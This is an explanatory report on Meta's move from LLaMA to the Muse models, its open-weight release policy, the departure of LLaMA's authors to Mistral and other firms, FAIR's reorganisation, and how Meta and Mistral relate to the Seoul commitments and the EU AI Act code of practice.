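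Better safeguards may be possible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including Biderman, removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data instead of teaching it to refuse questions about them. The model still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, though it could use the information when someone put it in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, still listed easily removed safeguards among the main problems of open weights, along with the impossibility of recalling a model or monitoring its use.

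On this evidence, the people who expected LLaMA to cause a disaster were wrong about that model. But LLaMA was weak by present standards, and we can infer little from its record about a model that can find security flaws or plan experiments. Moskovitz objected to where the releases are heading, and his objection has held up much better than Ladish's forecast.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta first set formal limits on release in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The framework defines catastrophic outcomes and rates models by how much they would help someone bring them about. If a model would uniquely enable such an outcome, Meta classes the risk as critical and stops development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, the risk is high, and Meta keeps the model inside the company until it has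 reduced the risk. Meta may release models with a moderate risk or less. The ratings are based on marginal risk, and Meta itself decides them. The framework does not cover most of the spam and harassment that worried the senators.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the last of the Llama family. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 the company replaced Llama in its products with Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first model of a new family from a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta kept the model's weights private. In July 2026 it released version 1.1 and an interface that let developers use the model on Meta's servers.

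The short closed period ended on 10 August, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that fits on a personal computer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models and compressed it to four bits per weight. Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) describes its licence as "permissive". In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Meta had mainly argued in 2023 that researchers needed access, but it now argued that the greater danger was a few institutions controlling the most powerful AI.

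A much larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each token. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model free of charge. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a change of direction, which is fair as long as the conditions are kept in mind.

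Meta gave the model extra safety training and announced that it had met the release thresholds of a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report later. The extra training may well be as removable as Llama 2's, so the most important question is how dangerous the model is without it.

Meta also held back its best models. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Version 1.3 had come out at the start of September, and Meta would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Two days before the October release, Meta had launched Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its "largest and most capable model yet" (Euronews, *Meta launches new ‘most capable’ AI models*, 2026). Opening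 an older model gives Meta some time to see how people misuse it on Meta's own servers before it releases the weights, which it can't take back. It also protects whatever Meta earns from the newest model.

Meta specifies "US" in its description of Muse Spark Open because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. In late 2024 Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen models spread quickly. By late 2025 Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of recent downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for about 16%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025).

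Supporters of release can fairly say that if Meta withheld a model today, people would download a Chinese one instead. This also weakens any safety policy that relies on Meta's restraint, because Meta's thresholds do not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

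## Why did most of LLaMA's authors leave, and what became of Mistral and the lab?

Guillaume Lample left Meta in early 2023, at about the time it announced LLaMA. That year he founded Mistral AI in Paris with Timothée Lacroix, another LLaMA author, and Arthur Mensch. Fortune (2025) dates the founding to April, while École Polytechnique (2023), the engineering school where Lample and Mensch studied, dates it to February. Lacroix stayed at Meta until June, according to Business Insider.

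Mensch came from Google DeepMind, although some news reports describe all three Mistral founders as former Meta researchers. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, he says that he spent two and a half years at DeepMind and that the three had known each other for ten years, since they were students. He also co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which helped work out the compute-optimal rule. His two co-founders were among those who deliberately trained models on more data than that rule recommends.

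Mistral had no product when it first raised money. Investors put in €105 million, valuing the company at €240 million including the new funds, according to The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023). They were betting on the founders' experience and on demand for a European rival to OpenAI. Mensch told the newspaper that the technology was transformative and "Europe needs to do something about it".

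### Mistral 7B

On 27 September 2023 Mistral posted a torrent link on X, without explanation, to the weights of Mistral 7B, a model with 7.3 billion parameters. Someone had leaked LLaMA by torrent seven months earlier, and two of LLaMA's authors, now at Mistral, were deliberately using the same method. Mistral released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows anyone to use, change and sell the work, without the restrictions in Llama 2's licence.

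Mistral reported that its model beat Llama 2 13B, which is nearly twice its size. Mistral's model scored 60.1% on MMLU, against 55.6% for Llama 2 13B, and 30.5% against 18.9% on the programming test HumanEval. In Mistral's table, Llama 2 13B led only on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, by 0.2 points. Mistral ran all the tests itself using the same procedure for each model, which is fairer than taking rivals' scores from their papers, though it had an interest in the result.

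One design change reduced the computation the model needed for long texts. In each layer, a token could draw directly on only the previous 4,096 tokens, though information from further back could still reach it indirectly through successive layers. This change does not explain the model's higher scores. Better or more plentiful training data probably does, but Mistral did not disclose its data.

Mistral also released a version trained to follow instructions, and acknowledged that this version had no moderation mechanism. The news site 404 Media soon reported that the model would give detailed instructions for murder. Users can train safeguards away, so leaving them out probably added little danger from determined people, but it made the model riskier for businesses that might offer it to the public without further work.

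### Who left, and when

In May 2025 Business Insider traced LLaMA's 14 authors through their LinkedIn profiles and found that 11 had left Meta. Five of the 11 were at Mistral.

| Author | Left Meta | Employer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Lample | early 2023 | Mistral AI |
| Edouard Grave | February 2023 | Kyutai |
| Gautier Izacard | March 2023 | Microsoft AI |
| Armand Joulin | May 2023 | Google DeepMind |
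| Timothée Lacroix | June 2023 | Mistral AI |
| Marie-Anne Lachaux | June 2023 | Mistral AI |
| Thibaut Lavril | June 2023 | Mistral AI |
| Eric Hambro | November 2023 | Anthropic |
| Aurélien Rodriguez | July 2024 | Cohere |
| Baptiste Rozière | August 2024 | Mistral AI |
| Naman Goyal | February 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab |

Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar were still at Meta. Meta has since broken up the Llama team and cut hundreds of AI jobs, so fewer than three may remain. The table also shows where people ended up, which is not always where they first went. Grave, for example, left Meta nine months before Kyutai, a non-profit lab, opened in November 2023.

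Half of LLaMA's authors had left within about four months of its announcement. In early September 2023, the news site The Information reported that more than half had left, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023). Business Insider's dates put the number at exactly seven, or half. The small difference may come from counting someone who had resigned but not yet left.

### Computing power, products and outside offers

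The Information blamed the departures on a fight over computing power, according to McKay's summary in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. The mostly American team behind OPT-175B and the Paris team building LLaMA needed the same scarce chips, and the Paris researchers felt shortchanged. The dispute went up the chain of command without being settled. A week before LLaMA's launch, Antoine Bordes, the head of the Paris lab, resigned, burnt out by overwork and keeping California hours. Meta later dropped OPT and put people from both teams to work on Llama 2.

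Joelle Pineau, then the head of FAIR, confirmed part of this to The Information. She said that leaders from different parts of the business divided up the computing power roughly every month, and she admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and others. Unnamed sources with direct knowledge of the matter, not Pineau, said that people had resigned over it. These sources described many of those leaving as embittered.

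Departures from the rival OPT team cast doubt on the idea that the Paris researchers left mainly because they had lost out on chips. If that were the main reason, the OPT team should have kept a larger share of its people. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal counted six of LLaMA's 14 authors (43%) as gone or about to go, and eight of OPT's 19 (42%) as gone. The comparison is rough, because OPT's authors had had nine more months in which to leave and had seen Meta abandon their model. The Paris team also did not go without chips for long, since it trained LLaMA-65B on twice as many as OPT-175B had used.

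Meta was also turning from research to products. In February 2023 it set up a group to build generative AI into its apps and staffed it partly from FAIR. The Wall Street Journal spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees about why Meta had fallen behind, and *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* lists staff turnover, too little computing power, misaligned priorities and caution after earlier controversies among the reasons. These are reasons for Meta's slow progress, so the idea that they also drove people out is an inference. Lample and Grave left too early to have been reacting to how the new group worked in practice. The change of priorities fits better with the exits of 2024 and 2025.

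The remaining explanation is the appeal of opportunities outside Meta. After ChatGPT came out, new AI companies wanted people who had trained a large language model from start to finish, and there were very few of them. Founders also got shares in their own company and control over what it built and released, which Meta could hardly offer. Lachaux and Lavril left in the same month as Lacroix and joined the same company, so the chance to keep working with colleagues probably mattered too.

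Asterès found that few researchers and engineers from the whole Paris lab had left Meta by 2025. The LLaMA team's losses were far heavier, which suggests that its members left because rivals wanted their particular skills, not because the lab was generally an unhappy place. However, Asterès checked its list with current FAIR members, who may have forgotten some people who left, so the true number could be higher.

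Outside offers were probably the main reason for the 2023 departures, and the quarrel over chips made those offers easier to accept. Meta might not have prevented the departures even if it had allocated its chips differently.

### FAIR after LLaMA

Fortune (2024) reported that Zuckerberg brought FAIR and the generative AI product team together in January 2024. Both now answered to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. FAIR remained a separate group, but its work had moved closer to the company's products. By then, eight of the 11 departing authors had already left.

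Pineau announced in April 2025 that she was leaving Meta after eight years. Her public post did not make the reason entirely clear, according to heise online's *Head of AI research leaves Meta*. She later joined Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Robert Fergus, one of FAIR's founders, returned from Google DeepMind to replace her.

The disappointing reception of Llama 4 that same month led to a much larger upheaval. LeCun later told the Financial Times that Meta's published scores for the model had been "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions for different tests. He recalls in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun also said he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first LLaMA, so he was describing other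 people's work.

In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. By August it had divided its new Superintelligence Labs into four groups, according to The Next Web (2026). Wang led TBD Lab, which was building language models. FAIR was another group, and the other two handled products and infrastructure. Meta dissolved the team responsible for the Llama models.

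On 22 October Meta announced that it would cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures* reports that the cuts affected FAIR as well as product and infrastructure teams. The Information also reported that FAIR's researchers faced extra reviews before publishing, and that some saw this as an attack on their freedom, according to heise online's *FAIR*. Meta denied it. If the report is right, Meta was giving up the freedom to publish, which was the main thing that had drawn academics to the Paris lab.

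### LeCun's departure and what is left in Paris

LeCun told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. Meta planned to partner with the startup, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

LeCun's own explanation combined scientific disagreement with resentment of his new boss, Wang. He considered language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, while Meta's new recruits were fully committed to them. He complained that product teams had passed over FAIR's new ideas for safe and proven ones, and that staying had become "politically difficult". He called Wang inexperienced in research and said of reporting to him, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." LeCun was promoting a rival approach when he gave this interview, so his verdict on Meta's strategy calls for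 some caution. The interview is still good evidence of why he left, but much weaker evidence about the LLaMA authors, half of whom had left by June 2023, two years before Wang arrived.

The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is in Paris. LeCun is its executive chair, and Alex LeBrun, who once worked at FAIR Paris, is chief executive. By April 2026 the company had raised $1 billion, and its founding team came almost entirely from Meta's research organisation, according to The Next Web.

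AMI Labs builds on V-JEPA, a method LeCun developed at Meta. A V-JEPA model is trained on video with parts hidden, and it predicts an abstract description of the missing parts rather than every pixel, because many pixels are unpredictable. Fortune (2025) reports that LeCun hopes models trained this way will learn how the physical world behaves and be able to plan actions in it, with uses in robotics, transport and health care. He expected small early versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years later. Language models have kept improving quickly since he called them a dead end, so his bet looks no safer than it did then.

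Meta still has a Paris office, but it is shrinking. La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) reported on 4 November that the French subsidiary was completing a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave. The plan follows a decision in April to cut 10% of Meta's staff worldwide. Thobel (2026), in *Meta France*, reports that the jobs are in Paris and the departures are voluntary. However, the headline of Erculisse (2026), *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France*, uses the French word for layoffs. Erculisse contrasts the plan with the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta is investing in AI.

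It is unclear how many of the 100 are researchers. In spring 2025 Asterès counted 88 people from the Paris lab who were still at Meta or finishing their theses there, some in other teams or other countries. The lab therefore probably made up less than a third of Meta's French workforce even before the October 2025 cuts, and Meta could carry out the whole plan without closing the lab.

### Mistral in 2026

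Mistral has grown while the lab has shrunk. The company raised $385 million in December 2023 at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, and €600 million in the summer of 2024 at almost €6 billion. In September 2025 it raised another €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025).

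A year later Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, nearly 90 times its June 2023 valuation. Mistral AI calls the round the largest share sale ever by a European technology company in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

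Mistral uses the word "sovereign" to mean that customers keep control of their data, models and computers. It sells products built on its models, help with adapting the models, and computing power. It lists Airbus, ASML and HSBC among more than 125 large customers. This business does not depend on keeping weights secret, since a bank that runs a free model on its own machines may still pay for help. But Mistral is less purely European than its pitch suggests. Its investors include the American companies Nvidia, BlackRock and Andreessen Horowitz, and a South Korean investor led its latest funding round.

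Nor has Mistral opened everything. It has used at least three kinds of terms:

- Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) and Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) have open weights under Apache 2.0. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token.
- Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) came with downloadable weights and a research licence, so companies had to pay for commercial use.
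- Mistral kept the weights of the first Mistral Large (February 2024) and of Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) private.

For two years, Mistral gave away small models and charged for its best ones. It then gave away Large 3, its biggest model at the time. By September 2026, its newest general models were Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5.

### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

In May 2024 Meta and Mistral were among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to define the level at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

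Meta published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the Paris summit. Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed the summit deadline for publishing a framework of its own. Meta's framework gives the company a lot of discretion, but outsiders can at least compare what Meta does with what it promised.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice as a recognised way of meeting them. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

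Mistral signed the code even though it was not enthusiastic about regulation. During the 2023 negotiations over the Act, Mensch had argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone. A week before the code came out, he joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Signing was probably easier than refusing for a company that sells to European governments and banks.

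The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. LLaMA-65B took about 5.5 × 10²³, one eighteenth of that threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, Mistral Large 3 would cross it at about 41 trillion training tokens, but Mistral did not say how many it used.

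For any model above the threshold, Mistral has to write a safety framework, test the model for severe risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Under the code, signatories only have to publish a summary of the framework, and only if that is needed to deal with the risks, so the public may learn less from Mistral's signing the code than from the document Meta published voluntarily.

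Despite its refusal, Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts developers from some paperwork if their model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, Apache 2.0 qualifies, but a licence like Llama's, with its limit on very large companies, does not.
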